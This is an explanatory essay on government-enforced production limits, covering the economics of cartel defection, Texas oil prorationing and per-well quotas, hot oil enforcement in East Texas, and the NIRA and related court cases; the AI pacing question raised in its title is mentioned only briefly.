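# State-enforced limits on output: oil prorationing, NIRA codes, crisis cartels and the AI companies' request for regulated restraint

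## Why private limits on output break down, and what the state can add

Under a state-enforced limit on output, a government makes competing firms produce less than they otherwise would, or enforces a limit the firms chose themselves. For decades from the 1930s, Texas restricted its total oil production and divided the permitted amount among its wells. In the United States, the National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA) of 1933 gave legal force to rules that industries wrote for themselves. Germany and Japan at different times allowed or organized production cuts during slumps. In 2026, companies that build the most advanced AI systems asked governments to help slow the growth of those systems' capabilities, a policy called pacing.

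The older cases all start from the same difficulty, which is that cartels are hard to hold together. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit output, prices or other competition among themselves. If they all sell less, the price rises and the group earns more. But each member would earn even more if the others kept to the limit while it sold as much as it liked. Economists call breaking the limit for this reason defection, and a cartel that cannot prevent it will not last.

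Ordinary business agreements are backed by the threat of a lawsuit, but cartel agreements mostly are not. *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co* (1898) involved six makers of cast-iron pipe who reserved some cities for particular members and auctioned other orders among themselves before the customer saw any bids. The federal appeals court explained that under common law, the judge-made law that American courts took over from England, a contract whose sole object was to restrain competition was void. Making one was not a crime, but no court would enforce it. The Sherman Act of 1890, the federal antitrust statute, made such contracts punishable where they affected trade between states.

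Courts could refuse to help a cartel even when it sued a customer for unpaid bills. In *Continental Wall Paper Company v. Louis Voight and Sons Company* (1909), more than thirty manufacturers had sold through a single company, which sued a customer for $56,762. By the defendant's account, the manufacturers had 98 percent of the country's wall paper between them. The U.S. Supreme Court would not help the company collect, because the customer had bought under the cartel's restrictive terms and payment would have carried out the illegal scheme. The manufacturers did have a private remedy against each other, since each had paid into a common pool and would forfeit its money by breaking the agreement. Such a deposit can partly replace a lawsuit, but only up to the amount deposited and only against firms that joined.

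Rules of this kind have become nearly universal only fairly recently. According to Russell Pittman, an economist quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Antitrust Enforcement Around the World* (2025), only 12 competition-law regimes existed in 1970 and about 40 in 1989; a current count is 135. Aydin and Büthe note in *Competition Law & Policy in Developing Countries* (2016) that such laws, at a minimum, prohibit agreements among competitors to fix prices or divide markets. European Union law also automatically voids agreements that limit production, but allows exemptions.

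### The gain from defection

In a simple example, four equal firms sell in a market where the price is P = 100 − Q. Q is their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. A single owner of all four would produce 45 units and sell them at 55, for a profit of 45 × 45 = 2,025. If the four firms agree to split this output equally, each produces 11.25 units and earns about 506.

Without an agreement, each firm picks its most profitable output given what the others produce, which economists call Cournot competition. Each firm then makes 18 units, the price falls to 28 and each earns 324. If three firms keep to 11.25 units each, or 33.75 in total, the fourth earns the most by defecting and producing 28.125.

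| | Total output | Price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four restrain | 45 | 55 | 506 each |
| Ordinary competition | 72 | 28 | 324 each |
| One defects, three restrain | 61.9 | 38.1 | 791 for the defector, 316 for each of the others |

The firms that keep to the agreement end up with 316, slightly worse than if none had been made. If the market opened only once, every firm would break the agreement.

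Firms usually meet again, and that gives them something to lose. How much it weighs depends on the discount factor δ, which Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, define as the value today of one euro of profit next period. At an interest rate R, δ = 1/(1 + R). Suppose that each firm restrains itself as long as everyone has done so in the past, and goes back to ordinary competition for good after any breach. A firm that keeps to the limit earns 506 in every period, which is worth 506/(1 − δ) today. A firm that defects earns 791 once and 324 in every later period, worth 791 + 324δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is the better choice if

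506/(1 − δ) ≥ 791 + 324δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (defect − collude)/(defect − compete) = (791 − 506)/(791 − 324) = 0.61.

In *Theory of Collusion*, Buccirossi (2022) derives the same condition for any market in which the three profits rank in this order. With ten firms instead of four, the profits are 203 for restraint, 67 for competition and 613 for defection. The threshold rises to 0.75 because each firm's share of the joint profit is smaller and a defector has more rivals to take business from. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on cartels that uses the same kind of market, shows that the threshold approaches 1 as the number of firms grows, so for any given degree of patience, the agreement fails once there are enough firms.

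### Why the threshold is harder to meet than it looks

A threshold of 0.61 corresponds to an interest rate of 64 percent per period. If a period is a year, hardly any firm discounts the future that steeply, and even the ten-firm cartel should hold. It is therefore hard to explain with the simple model why cartels fail at all. The problem is its assumptions that everyone sees a breach at once, that the market goes on forever, and that the other firms carry out their threat.

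Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that any agreement its members could profitably break needs enforcement, which consists mainly of detecting secret price cuts. If each discount has a 1 percent chance of coming to a rival's notice, discounts to 100 customers have a 63 percent chance of doing so, and discounts to 1,000 customers are practically certain to. Price-cutters therefore favor a few large buyers. Their rivals seldom see the price itself and have to infer it from customers who change suppliers, which customers also do for other reasons. Stigler calculated that a firm's total incentive to cut prices secretly rises roughly in proportion to the number of its rivals.

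Governments that buy by sealed bid and then read out the bids are the exception, because they show the cartel whether any member has undercut the agreed price. The pipe makers' record fits this. When a public contract was let in St. Louis, the member the cartel had chosen won at $24 a ton, while two others put in slightly higher bids for show. Another member could have delivered the pipe at a profit for $17 to $18 a ton.

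Slow detection makes a cartel much harder to sustain. If the defector in the four-firm example goes unnoticed for four periods, it collects 791 four times before competition returns, and the minimum discount factor that sustains the cartel rises to the fourth root of 0.61, or 0.88. A cartel that cannot monitor its members well has to settle for smaller cuts in output. If the four firms hold total output to 60 instead of 45, they earn 450 each, a defector can earn at most 506, and a discount factor of 0.31 is enough with immediate detection. Stigler expected weakly policed cartels to set prices not far above the competitive level.

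Private limits on output are also harder to sustain when the firms may not survive. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an industry in which an outside inventor may drive all the existing firms out of business in any period. The firms then act as if they were less patient, because they multiply every future profit by the chance that they will still be there to earn it. If they have a one-in-five chance of being driven out each period, the four firms need a discount factor of 0.76 instead of 0.61. If defection also goes unnoticed for four periods, they need a discount factor above 1, so no amount of patience would be enough.

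Carrying out the threat of a price war hurts the firms that wage it. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) cites histories of the American bromine and sugar cartels in the early twentieth century, whose members rarely answered a breach with massive retaliation. They matched it with small breaches of their own or renegotiated.

None of this makes failure inevitable. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many empirical studies and found that cartels last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, while many others last five to ten years or even decades. Successful cartels put effort into joint sales agencies and regular reporting so that they seldom need to punish anyone. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cheating ends cartels less often than new entry and disputes over terms when conditions change. Their samples are far from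 random (prosecutors chose some of them), so the averages deserve some caution. But they do suggest that many cartels can contain Stigler's problem with effort. Davies and Olczak, economists at the University of East Anglia, also warn against relying too heavily on the simple model. Prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very unequal size, while the theory predicts fewer and more equal firms.

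Outsiders and differences in cost are the other two weaknesses. An outsider is a producer that the limit does not bind, such as a non-member, a new entrant or a foreign supplier. Suppose a fifth firm, also with a cost of 10, enters the example while the four members keep to their combined 45 units. It will produce 22.5, the price will drop from 55 to 32.5, and the outsider will earn 506 while each member earns 253. The pipe makers ran into this problem in Atlanta, which they had reserved for one member. That member bid $24 a ton, and a Philadelphia firm underbid it despite the difference in freight. Differences in cost cause trouble inside the group because a low-cost producer wants a lower price and a larger share than a high-cost one does. It also has less to fear if the agreement collapses, because it can still make money at prices that ruin its rivals. Ivaldi and colleagues work out a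 case in which two firms split sales equally and customers will pay up to some fixed price. If that price is 100 and the firms' costs are 10 and 28, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.63. The members can give the low-cost producer a bigger share to keep it in, but only until the high-cost one would rather defect.

### What a state can add

A government can supply several things that a private cartel has to do without.

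- Immunity from antitrust law lets firms meet openly and keep records. It usually takes the form of an antitrust exemption, a legal rule that shields specified cooperation among competitors. Stigler thought that output quotas with inspection were the ideal way to police a cartel, and that legal cartels used them widely; illegal ones avoid them because they leave traces in the production records. Immunity does nothing by itself about defection.
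- A legal duty can bind firms that never signed. In the example it would bring the fifth producer under the limit. It also weakens the position of a firm that stays out in the hope of better terms.
- Inspectors can demand production figures and check them. If they cut the time to detection from four periods to one, the threshold in the example falls from 0.88 back to 0.61.
- Penalties replace the price war. The defector gains 285 in its first period, so an expected penalty above 285 (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) makes restraint pay even for a firm that gives the future no weight. Rivals need only report the breach, which costs them little. Firms do have to believe in the penalty, and under the NIRA codes they stopped believing in it within a year.
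- Tariffs, import quotas or licenses for new plants can keep outside supply away. A duty to restrain output stops at the border, so where foreign producers matter the other powers achieve little without this one.

Which of these a government supplies depends largely on how it gets involved. In Texas, the state itself set each oil producer's quota, or share of permitted output. Under the NIRA, firms drafted the rules and the government made them legally binding, even on competitors who had not helped draft them. A government can also permit an agreement and leave the members to police it, as it may do with a crisis cartel, an agreement to cut output or capacity in a slump. American law makes no such allowance today. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crisis Cartels* (2011), a submission to the OECD, states that cartels get no special treatment in a downturn, partly because of lessons from the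 Great Depression. Officials can also press firms to produce less without a binding order by relying on their other powers over them, as Japanese ministries did in what was called administrative guidance.

These forms overlap, and a government that begins by permitting a cartel may later compel it. The most important difference is probably who sets the limit. Firms that set their own limit and can count on the state to enforce it will aim for close to 45 units in the example. Officials might also choose that figure, under pressure or by mistake, but they have no profit of their own at stake. If the state only permits a cartel, firms still face most of the problems of a private one, apart from the risk of prosecution.

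### Restraint for profit and restraint to prevent harm

The limits discussed so far were meant only to raise prices. A government may also want less output because production harms people who neither make nor buy the product. Competing firms ignore this harm because they do not pay for it, and a firm that cuts back alone mostly shifts business to its rivals. Firms are therefore tempted to defect much as they are in a cartel, and the tools for dealing with that temptation are much the same.

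One limit can serve both purposes. If each unit in the example does 30 worth of damage to third parties, the right total is 60 units, where buyers value the last unit at its full cost of 40. Ordinary competition produces 72, so a limit is justified. But the limit also raises the price from 28 to 40 and each firm's profit from 324 to 450. The increase in profit is a rent, meaning profit above the competitive level that exists because supply is restricted, and the firms keep it if they get their quotas for free. If the damage were 45 per unit, the right total would be 45 units, which is also what the cartel would have chosen.

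Higher profits under a limit therefore do not show that the harm was a pretext. The size of the limit is better evidence. If each unit does 30 of damage, the harm justifies a limit of 60 units, but firms free to choose would set it at 45. They would also choose 45 if the damage were 10 or zero.

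## Dividing a production limit among producers: oil quotas in Texas

Unlike the firms in the earlier example, Texas oil producers could save money by limiting output even if the price of oil stayed the same. Several producers usually drew on the same underground reservoir, and pumping fast damaged it for all of them.

In a typical reservoir, oil lies under pressure between a layer of natural gas above and a layer of water below. When a well pierces the rock, the pressure pushes oil to the surface, and more oil flows toward the well from the surrounding rock, including from under the neighbors' land. Under the rule of capture, which American courts applied to oil, the oil belongs to whoever brings it up. A leaseholder who leaves oil in the ground may therefore lose it to the firm next door. Economists call a resource that many users draw on a common pool.

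If producers sharing a field rush to extract its oil, gas and water escape along with it, the pressure drops, and some of the oil stays trapped or needs expensive pumping. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes the Hendrick field of West Texas, where firms drilled almost without restriction from June 1927 to May 1928. They drilled one $57,000 well for every 10 acres, although one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly. In the first five months of 1928 they also spent $3.8 million on extra storage for the oil they had extracted so hastily.

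Some firms gained from fast pumping. A firm that holds most of a field mainly drains its own land and bears most of the damage, while a small firm can draw much of its oil from other people's leases. Seven firms in the East Texas field held only 94 acres in total and produced 50,000 barrels a day, or about 500 barrels an acre, against a field average of 10. Every firm in the four-firm example earned more under the agreement than under open competition, but these seven had good reason to prefer no limit, and they challenged the state's quotas in court.

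### How many firms could agree

On some fields, operators tried to divide a limited output among themselves before the state intervened. Libecap and Wiggins compared five large fields in Texas and Oklahoma, all discovered between 1926 and 1930. They expected agreement to be easier where a few large firms dominated. To measure concentration, they squared each firm's share of the wells, added the squares and took the inverse. Four firms with 25 percent each give 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, the result is 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 1.9, so the field is about as concentrated as one with two equal firms.

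| Field | Firms | Equivalent number of equal firms | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yates, Texas | 6 | 1.9 | Private agreement within two months, full compliance |
| Oklahoma City | 18 | 5.0 | Private agreement within a month, then growing violations and state control |
| Hendrick, Texas | 18 | 10.0 | No private agreement, full compliance under state control |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 27 | 14.0 | No private agreement, full compliance under state control |
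| East Texas | 147 | 64.6 | No private agreement, compliance only under military occupation in 1931 and federal rules in 1933 |

From this they conclude that private agreement required the equivalent of fewer than five equal firms, that state enforcement worked at about 10 to 12, and that much less concentrated fields required troops. Oklahoma City and Seminole fall slightly outside these cutoffs, and five fields are too few to locate them precisely, especially as none had the equivalent of between 14 and 65 equal firms. Still, the pattern of less concentrated fields needing more force is striking, and drilling costs do not explain it, since wells were cheap at both Yates and East Texas, which had opposite outcomes.

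The Yates operators first assigned quotas by well, found that this led to too much drilling, and switched to quotas based on acreage. They hired an umpire to check compliance. By October 1928 they were holding the field's output below 150,000 barrels a day, against a nominal capacity of 4 million. By contrast, the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* reports that several large companies stayed out of the agreement and overproduction continued. It also reports that the state's attorney general had informally promised to overlook the agreement. That promise gave the operators little protection against an antitrust suit, and according to Libecap and Wiggins they asked the state in 1928 to enforce their contract because they feared prosecution.

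The Oklahoma City agreement came under strain when drilling spread from open country into the city, where landowners held small lots. The number of firms rose by 57 between December 1929 and February 1932, and 45 of the new firms had fewer than five wells each. The larger operators had already asked the state to restrict output.

East Texas is a less clear test of how well a state can control many firms, because its regulators were also losing in court. Coleman (2021) recounts in *State Energy Cartels* that judges struck down all nineteen orders Texas issued in 1932 to limit production. But the lawsuits were connected to the number of firms. Libecap and Wiggins identified more than 50 firms that sued over the quotas or appeared on lists of violators, and only one was among the field's 24 largest.

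### From a demand forecast to a well's allowable

The Railroad Commission of Texas handled prorationing, the division of a limited total output among fields and wells. The Commission already regulated pipelines when the state gave it authority over oil production in 1919. It first used that authority to limit a field's output in 1928, at Hendrick, and by the mid-1930s it was prorating output across the whole state every month.

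The federal Bureau of Mines forecast demand, and from 1935 the main producing states used its forecasts to agree on a production level for each state. They had not formally committed to these levels, but Coleman cites a contemporary account that they largely kept to them. Buyers filed nominations, statements of how much they planned to take in the coming month. The Commission then set a state total and divided it among the fields, and each field's share among its wells. A well's allowable was the amount it could lawfully produce.

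Marginal wells had so little capacity that their owners would have abandoned them early if the state had cut their output, leaving some oil in the ground for good. The Commission therefore first subtracted the output of exempt wells from the total, then divided the rest among the other wells. The Texas Administrative Code still defines curtailing a marginal well below its marginal limit as "waste".

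Suppose that demand is 1,000 barrels a day and that exempt wells produce 400. The other wells could produce 2,400 but have only 600 to share. The fraction of capacity they may use is

(demand − exempt output)/(capacity of the other wells) = (1,000 − 400)/2,400 = 25 percent.

The Commission usually expressed this fraction as a number of producing days. At 25 percent, a well could run at its full permitted rate for seven and a half days of a 30-day month and had to stay shut for the rest. The order for May 1956 allowed wells in many fields 16 producing days. According to The Texas Observer (1982), the number fell as low as eight or nine in the 1960s.

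If demand falls by 10 percent, to 900 barrels, the exempt wells still produce 400. The other wells' output drops by 17 percent, to 500 barrels, or 21 percent of their capacity. In general, the percentage cut for the non-exempt wells is the percentage fall in demand divided by their share of total output before the fall, here 10/0.6. The same fall in demand therefore means a larger percentage cut for them when the exempt wells' share is larger.

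In practice the exempt group could become very large. *Railroad Commission of Texas et al. v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1940) gives figures from a 1938 order for the East Texas field. Marginal wells, which could each produce up to 20 barrels a day, took about 385,000 of the field's total of 522,000 barrels a day. The Commission divided the remaining 136,000 or so among the better wells by letting each produce 2.32 percent of its hourly capacity per day. The company that sued had some of the best wells in the field and got about 22 barrels a day from each, which under that formula means such a well could have produced some 950 barrels in a single hour. Cutting the field total by another 10 percent without shrinking the exemption would have reduced the better wells' output by 38 percent and left the company's wells with about 14 barrels a day each, less than a marginal well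 could produce.

The company argued that this amounted to a flat quota per well, which let its neighbors drain the oil under its land. Two lower courts agreed that the order confiscated its property. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, with three justices dissenting. The majority held that judges should not choose among experts' formulas, and that the Commission could consider how closing small wells would affect the state's economy. The Court upheld the Commission's formula for the field again in 1941.

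The exemption was also open to abuse. In East Texas, state law allowed pumping wells 40 barrels a day when free-flowing wells got 37, so firms spent $3,500 a well to put pumps on wells that did not need them. *Railroad Commission v. Sample* concerned nine "dummy" wells that were together allowed about 125 barrels a day. Experts concluded that the nine had never been able to produce more than 16 in total. An operator with a good well nearby could produce more than that well's limit and report the extra oil as coming from the dummy wells.

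### What a quota per well costs

Suppose two leases of equal size each have 182,500 barrels of recoverable oil under them. One has a single well and the other has four, and the state limits their combined output to 100 barrels a day. Under a quota by acreage, each lease produces 50 barrels a day. Under a quota per well, each well gets 20, so the first lease produces 20 and the second 80. When the oil runs out after ten years under the per-well quota, the first leaseholder will have recovered 73,000 barrels and the second 292,000, of which 109,500 came from under the neighbor's land.

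The first leaseholder can respond by drilling three more wells. Each of the eight wells then gets 12.5 barrels, and the leases are back to 50 each. Total output has not changed, and if one well per lease would have been enough, six of the eight are wasted. The quota stops firms from competing on output, so they compete by drilling instead.

In September 1931 the Commission allowed each well in East Texas 225 barrels a day. At a dollar a barrel, a new well would have earned back its $26,000 cost in about four months, before running expenses. Firms drilled an average of 110 wells a week over the next year and a half, and the Commission had to keep lowering the quota per well to limit the field's total output. By December 1932 the quota was 37 barrels a day. Small firms ended up with one well for every 9 acres, and the 24 largest with one for every 14. Engineers later told a congressional committee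 that 3,000 wells could have drained the field, and the committee reported that the quota rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells. At $26,000 each, those would have cost about $600 million. A 1937 industry estimate put the waste at over $200 million.

Libecap and Wiggins argue that regulators kept using per-well quotas because small firms would not have accepted anything else. A quota based on acreage would have taken away these firms' gains from drainage, while a per-well quota let them recover some of their lost output by drilling more wells. When the state took over at Yates, it replaced the private acreage quota with one based half on the number of wells, and firms promptly drilled 51 new wells for $750,000. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* describes the same bargain from the Railroad Commission's side. Ernest Thompson, the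 Railroad Commission's dominant member from the 1930s to 1965, won over small producers with exceptions to the rules on well spacing and allowables. These exceptions led to thousands of marginal wells, whose costs consumers paid.

The bargain also limited what Texas could do to support the price of oil. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization*, compared Texas with Saudi Arabia, the largest producer in OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. Both had a reputation as swing producers, which vary their output so that others can keep theirs steady. They found that politics in Texas shaped the quotas in favor of high-cost producers, which reduced the Texas cartel's total profit. Politics also left the state little room to adjust its total output.

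The earlier arithmetic helps explain the second finding. Suppose the 1,000 barrels Texas produces in the example are 40 percent of the country's supply, which was roughly the state's actual share. National demand is then 2,500 barrels. If demand falls by 10 percent and every state shares the cut, the non-exempt wells in Texas lose 17 percent, as before. If Texas absorbs the whole cut, its total drops to 750 barrels, of which the exempt wells still take 400. The non-exempt wells are left with 350 barrels instead of 600, a loss of 42 percent. Texas politicians were unlikely to ask that of their own producers for the benefit of other states. Instead, the producing states held the posted price steady and spread the cuts among themselves. Smith and Libecap judge that OPEC had a harder coordination problem than the American states, yet its members, particularly Saudi Arabia, still strongly influenced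 world prices.

### Running a field as one unit

Unitization would have removed the problem of dividing quotas within a field. One operator runs the whole field, and the leaseholders share costs and revenues by a fixed formula, so nobody gains by draining anyone else's oil. But by 1947 only 12 of some 3,000 American fields were fully unitized. In *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) measured how much of the oil in three states came from such fields.

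| | 1948 | 1975 | When a unit could form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming (largely federal land) | 58% | 82% | Before drilling, by majority |
| Oklahoma | 9% | 38% | After development, with 63 percent support from 1951 |
| Texas | 0% | 20% | After development, by unanimous consent |

Agreeing on shares was the hard part. The shares had to be permanent, because once a single operator rearranges the wells, nobody can tell whose land the oil came from. By the time they negotiated, each firm had its own drilling data and engineers to interpret them. On the Prentice field in West Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years. A firm that thought the others undervalued its lease had good reason to hold out. On federal land, firms formed the unit before anyone knew where the oil was, so they could divide shares by acreage.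 Libecap and Wiggins estimated that from 1948 to 1975, federal policy raised the unitized share by an average of 58 percentage points over the Texas level, and the Oklahoma rules raised it by 37, after allowing for differences in field size and depletion.

They conclude more broadly that the forces that block a private agreement also limit the regulation a government can adopt. Texas fits this conclusion well, because small firms that refused to join units there also lobbied against laws that would have made them join. Legislators passed a law on voluntary units in 1949 only after strengthening the unanimity requirement, and bills for compulsory units failed for the next 26 years. Oklahoma, where producers were larger on average, passed a compulsory law in 1945 despite opposition, but the law exempted old fields and at first required 85 percent support.

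Other evidence from Libecap and Wiggins suggests that the claim is too strong if it means that regulation can do no better than private bargaining. At Hendrick and Seminole, firms that had failed to agree on quotas complied once the state imposed them. Oklahoma's law survived an attempt at repeal, and it bound owners who had not consented in 134 of 261 sampled units. The Wyoming figures also support the claim less than they appear to, because the federal government owned the land and collected royalties, so it gained directly from efficient production, and it faced few small leaseholders. On older federal fields, where drilling began before negotiations, talks broke down much as they did in Texas. Timing and ownership may therefore explain more of the gap than the politics of small firms.

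Earlier regulation in Texas had created part of the opposition to unitization. Quotas per well and exemptions from spacing rules gave small leases an advantage, which their owners defended because unitization would have ended it. The state's antitrust law had also made unitization effectively illegal until 1949, so lobbying isn't needed to explain the zero for 1948. Resistance from firms seems to have pushed Texas toward a cruder and costlier kind of regulation rather than stopped it from regulating.

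### Conservation or price-fixing

Officials defended prorationing as a way to conserve oil, and careless drilling did endanger the supply. At the Hendrick field, it had flooded more than half of the wells within a year of discovery. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that the 1928 order, which limited production to about 20 percent of capacity, extended the field's life by an estimated 20 to 50 percent.

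Some of the other figures cited in favor of prorationing are less convincing. In the 1920s the Federal Oil Conservation Board put recovery at 20 to 25 percent of the oil under uncontrolled production and 85 to 90 percent under controlled production. The second figure is hard to believe, since a trade journal estimated in 1957 that even fully unitized fields recovered 44 percent. Libecap and Wiggins also cite a comparison by the economist Erich Zimmermann, in which ten fields discovered before regulation produced 8.6 percent of their peak output after fifteen years, while ten discovered after it produced 73.9 percent. But prorationing raises this percentage by lowering the peak. A field that produces 100 barrels at its peak and 8.6 in its fifteenth year is at 8.6 percent of peak, but if the state had capped it at 12 barrels, the same 8.6 would be 72 percent. The comparison shows that regulated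 fields had flatter production, but it is much weaker evidence of how much oil they yielded in total.

Estimates of prorationing's costs and savings conflict mainly because they assume different alternatives. The economist Morris Adelman calculated that it added $4 billion a year to production costs, and the remedy he had in mind was unitization, which means running each field as a single unit. Industry sources in the late 1940s credited prorationing with saving $10 billion a year in unnecessary wells, compared with unrestrained drilling. The industry had an interest in a high number, but prorationing could still have raised costs relative to the first alternative and lowered them relative to the second. It was probably better than the rule of capture alone and clearly worse than unitization.

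Protecting reservoirs does not explain why the limit followed demand. A field's safe rate of production depends on its rock and pressure, not on how much oil refiners want. In 1931 a federal court accepted that Texas could restrict production to prevent physical damage, but held that state law did not allow limits meant to raise prices. The legislature changed the law in November 1932 to let the Commission consider market demand. According to *State Non-Utility Regulation of Natural Gas Production, Transportation and Marketing*, raising prices was a clear purpose of limits based on demand, though officials often denied it. Texas could raise prices because it had 55 percent of the country's oil reserves around 1950 and, later, because the federal government limited imports of foreign oil.

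Limits based on demand have their own conservation argument. When oil sells for 10 cents a barrel, as it did at Hendrick, owners abandon weak wells that would be worth running at a normal price, and the surplus goes into storage. This justifies preventing a price collapse, but it doesn't determine how high the price should be. Many of the buyers who paid that price lived in other states and had no vote in Texas. David Prindle, a historian of the Commission whom Coleman quotes, called prorationing both a means of conservation and a stratagem for price-fixing.

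The Commission's later practice gives a rough idea of how much of the restriction was for conservation and how much was to match demand. In the 1970s it stopped holding output down to match demand and set the allowable at 100 percent. The Texas Observer explains that this let every well produce as much as it could without reducing the amount of oil finally recovered. If the 1960s allowables were percentages of a similar maximum, eight or nine producing days a month gave non-exempt wells less than 30 percent of the output that conservation permitted, and the remaining cut of more than 70 percent was made to match demand.

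## Stopping output beyond the quota: hot oil, imports and the end of Texas control

Limits that kept good wells shut for much of the month gave their owners a strong reason to run them anyway, and in East Texas many did. Hot oil, which was produced or shipped in excess of the state allowable, sold at a discount. But other producers' restraint still propped up its price, and some of it came from under neighbors' land. Texas needed about four years and outside help to suppress most of it.

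### Injunctions, then soldiers

Drillers struck oil in East Texas in October 1930 and had completed more than 2,200 wells a year later. By June 1931 the field was producing over 300,000 barrels a day, and the Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that oil sold for as little as 10 cents a barrel that year. In April the Railroad Commission had ordered limits on the field's output, but producers obtained an injunction against the order. C. V. Terrell, one of the three railroad commissioners, complained that such cases could take six months to two years, and that the operators who sued ran their wells wide open in the meantime. Slow courts help a defector just as slow detection does in the four-firm example.

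Low quotas also made compliance expensive. In 1933 Marshall and Meyers, quoted in *Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime*, pointed out that an operator had to cover taxes, transport and running costs before a well made a profit. A small quota could therefore leave the owner short of money even at a fair price.

On August 4, 1931, the governor of Oklahoma declared martial law and put the National Guard in control of the ground around every well in 29 fields. On August 17 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas sent troops into East Texas and shut down the whole field. Time's *East Texas Prorated* reported that it reopened after 19 days, under the quota per well that set off the rush to drill. The posted price, which large buyers publicly offered for oil, was 83 cents a barrel by November and reached $1.10 in October 1932. Some producers exceeded their limits even with soldiers in the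 field, but reported output stayed near 340,000 barrels a day for most of 1932.

Many small producers distrusted the operation. Sterling had helped found Humble Oil, one of the large companies that wanted prorationing. The Texas Observer's *Background of the Oil Majors' Texas Power* (1959) reports that some independents called the enforcement "organized thievery."

In *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1932), a refiner challenged Oklahoma's limits on oil production as a taking of its property. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits based on market demand, accepting a finding that Oklahoma had not adopted them to fix prices. It also held that producing oil was not itself interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states. Texas passed its own market-demand law that November.

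*Sterling v. Constantin*, decided in December, concerned the method of enforcement. After a federal court blocked the Commission's limits, Sterling had ordered the troops to enforce his own. The Supreme Court held that judges could review a governor's claim of an emergency and that no military necessity had justified his orders. Texas now had the legal authority to match output to demand but could no longer use troops to enforce its limits.

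The last troops left on December 21, 1932. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, the Railroad Commission then had to supervise 9,300 wells with inspectors who were poorly qualified and easy to intimidate. Saboteurs dynamited one pipeline three times in March 1933. Trade-press estimates of the field's hot oil rose from about 100,000 barrels a day in February to almost 380,000 in late March, when the legal limit was 400,000. On April 25 the posted price fell to 10 cents a barrel. By then the Railroad Commission had raised the limit to about 800,000 barrels a day, but the field still averaged just over a million in May.

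### Why Texas could not police oil leaving the state

Ernest Thompson later described the problem to the Senate Finance Committee (*Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce*, 1937). The Commission at first checked each well, but this became impossible once there were five or six thousand. It then checked the pipelines, trucks and railroad tank cars that carried the oil away. Nobody could move oil without a tender, a shipping permit showing which well had produced the oil and when. The Commission kept an account for each producer and charged shipments against it.

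The railroads' lawyers soon found that a railroad faced a state penalty of $1,000 a day for carrying oil without a tender and a federal penalty of the same size for refusing an interstate shipment. Texas could not remove the federal penalty because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Railroads obtained an injunction against state interference and carried the oil.

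Even when they meant to sell oil in Texas, some producers addressed the shipment to a buyer in another state, which put it beyond the Commission's reach, and diverted it to a local buyer on the way. Others hid the oil before it reached a railroad. Investigators caught one company sending it to a refinery through a secret pipe. Once hot oil had mixed with legal oil, nobody could tell them apart. By the end of 1933 the field had 53 small refineries, some built just to process crude that had no other outlet. Their illegal gasoline typically sold for half a cent to a cent per gallon less than legal gasoline.

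Texas and its neighbors also had little control over one another's output. In 1929 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed holding world output to its 1928 level. Federal officials replied that they could not grant immunity from antitrust law and suggested an agreement among the producing states instead. In 1931 a committee set up by several governors suggested a limit for each state, but in one week that July, Texas exceeded its limit by 38 percent and the country exceeded the combined limit by 15 percent.

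### The federal ban on hot oil

By 1933 the governors of the main producing states were asking the federal government for help. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, wanted the power to set production and prices nationwide. Texas politicians fought this, and Congress adopted a narrower measure. Section 9(c) of the NIRA, signed on June 16, 1933, let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond a state's limit. The states still decided how much each well could produce. A separate NIRA code for the petroleum industry allocated total production among the states.

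The posted price in East Texas recovered quickly, from 50 cents on June 19 to 90 cents on September 8 and $1 on September 29. It is hard to say how much section 9(c) contributed, because Texas had cut the field's limit by about 300,000 barrels a day on June 13 and the first federal allocations took effect on September 8.

The June order was also easier for the Commission to defend in court because it based the limit on measurements of reservoir pressure. Thompson credited those measurements with persuading federal judges that the restriction served a physical purpose. In 15 days of nearly uncontrolled production that spring, the field yielded 12 million barrels and its pressure dropped by 65 pounds. Over the following three and a half years, it yielded 526 million barrels and its pressure dropped by 64 pounds. The comparison probably overstates the lasting damage from those 15 days, since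 water flowing into the reservoir restores some pressure when production slows. But the gap is large enough to be good evidence that the unrestricted rate was harmful.

Hot oil kept flowing after prices recovered. In the autumn of 1934 Time's *Boiling Oil* put the flow in East Texas at 100,000 barrels a day or more. A federal tender board had just opened in the field to enforce section 9(c). It took advice from Captain E. N. Stanley, the Commission's chief enforcement officer, who approved about one application in seven. One applicant had paid a fine of 7½ cents a barrel on illegal oil, which was little deterrent with crude at $1 a barrel. Stanley still recommended refusing the tender after the applicant obtained a state court order requiring officials to issue it.

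On January 7, 1935, the Supreme Court struck down section 9(c) in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. The Court ruled that Congress had unconstitutionally transferred legislative power by letting the President decide whether to ban hot oil without giving him a policy or standard to follow. The Court did not question Congress's own power to impose the ban, and Congress did so 46 days later in the Connally Hot Oil Act.

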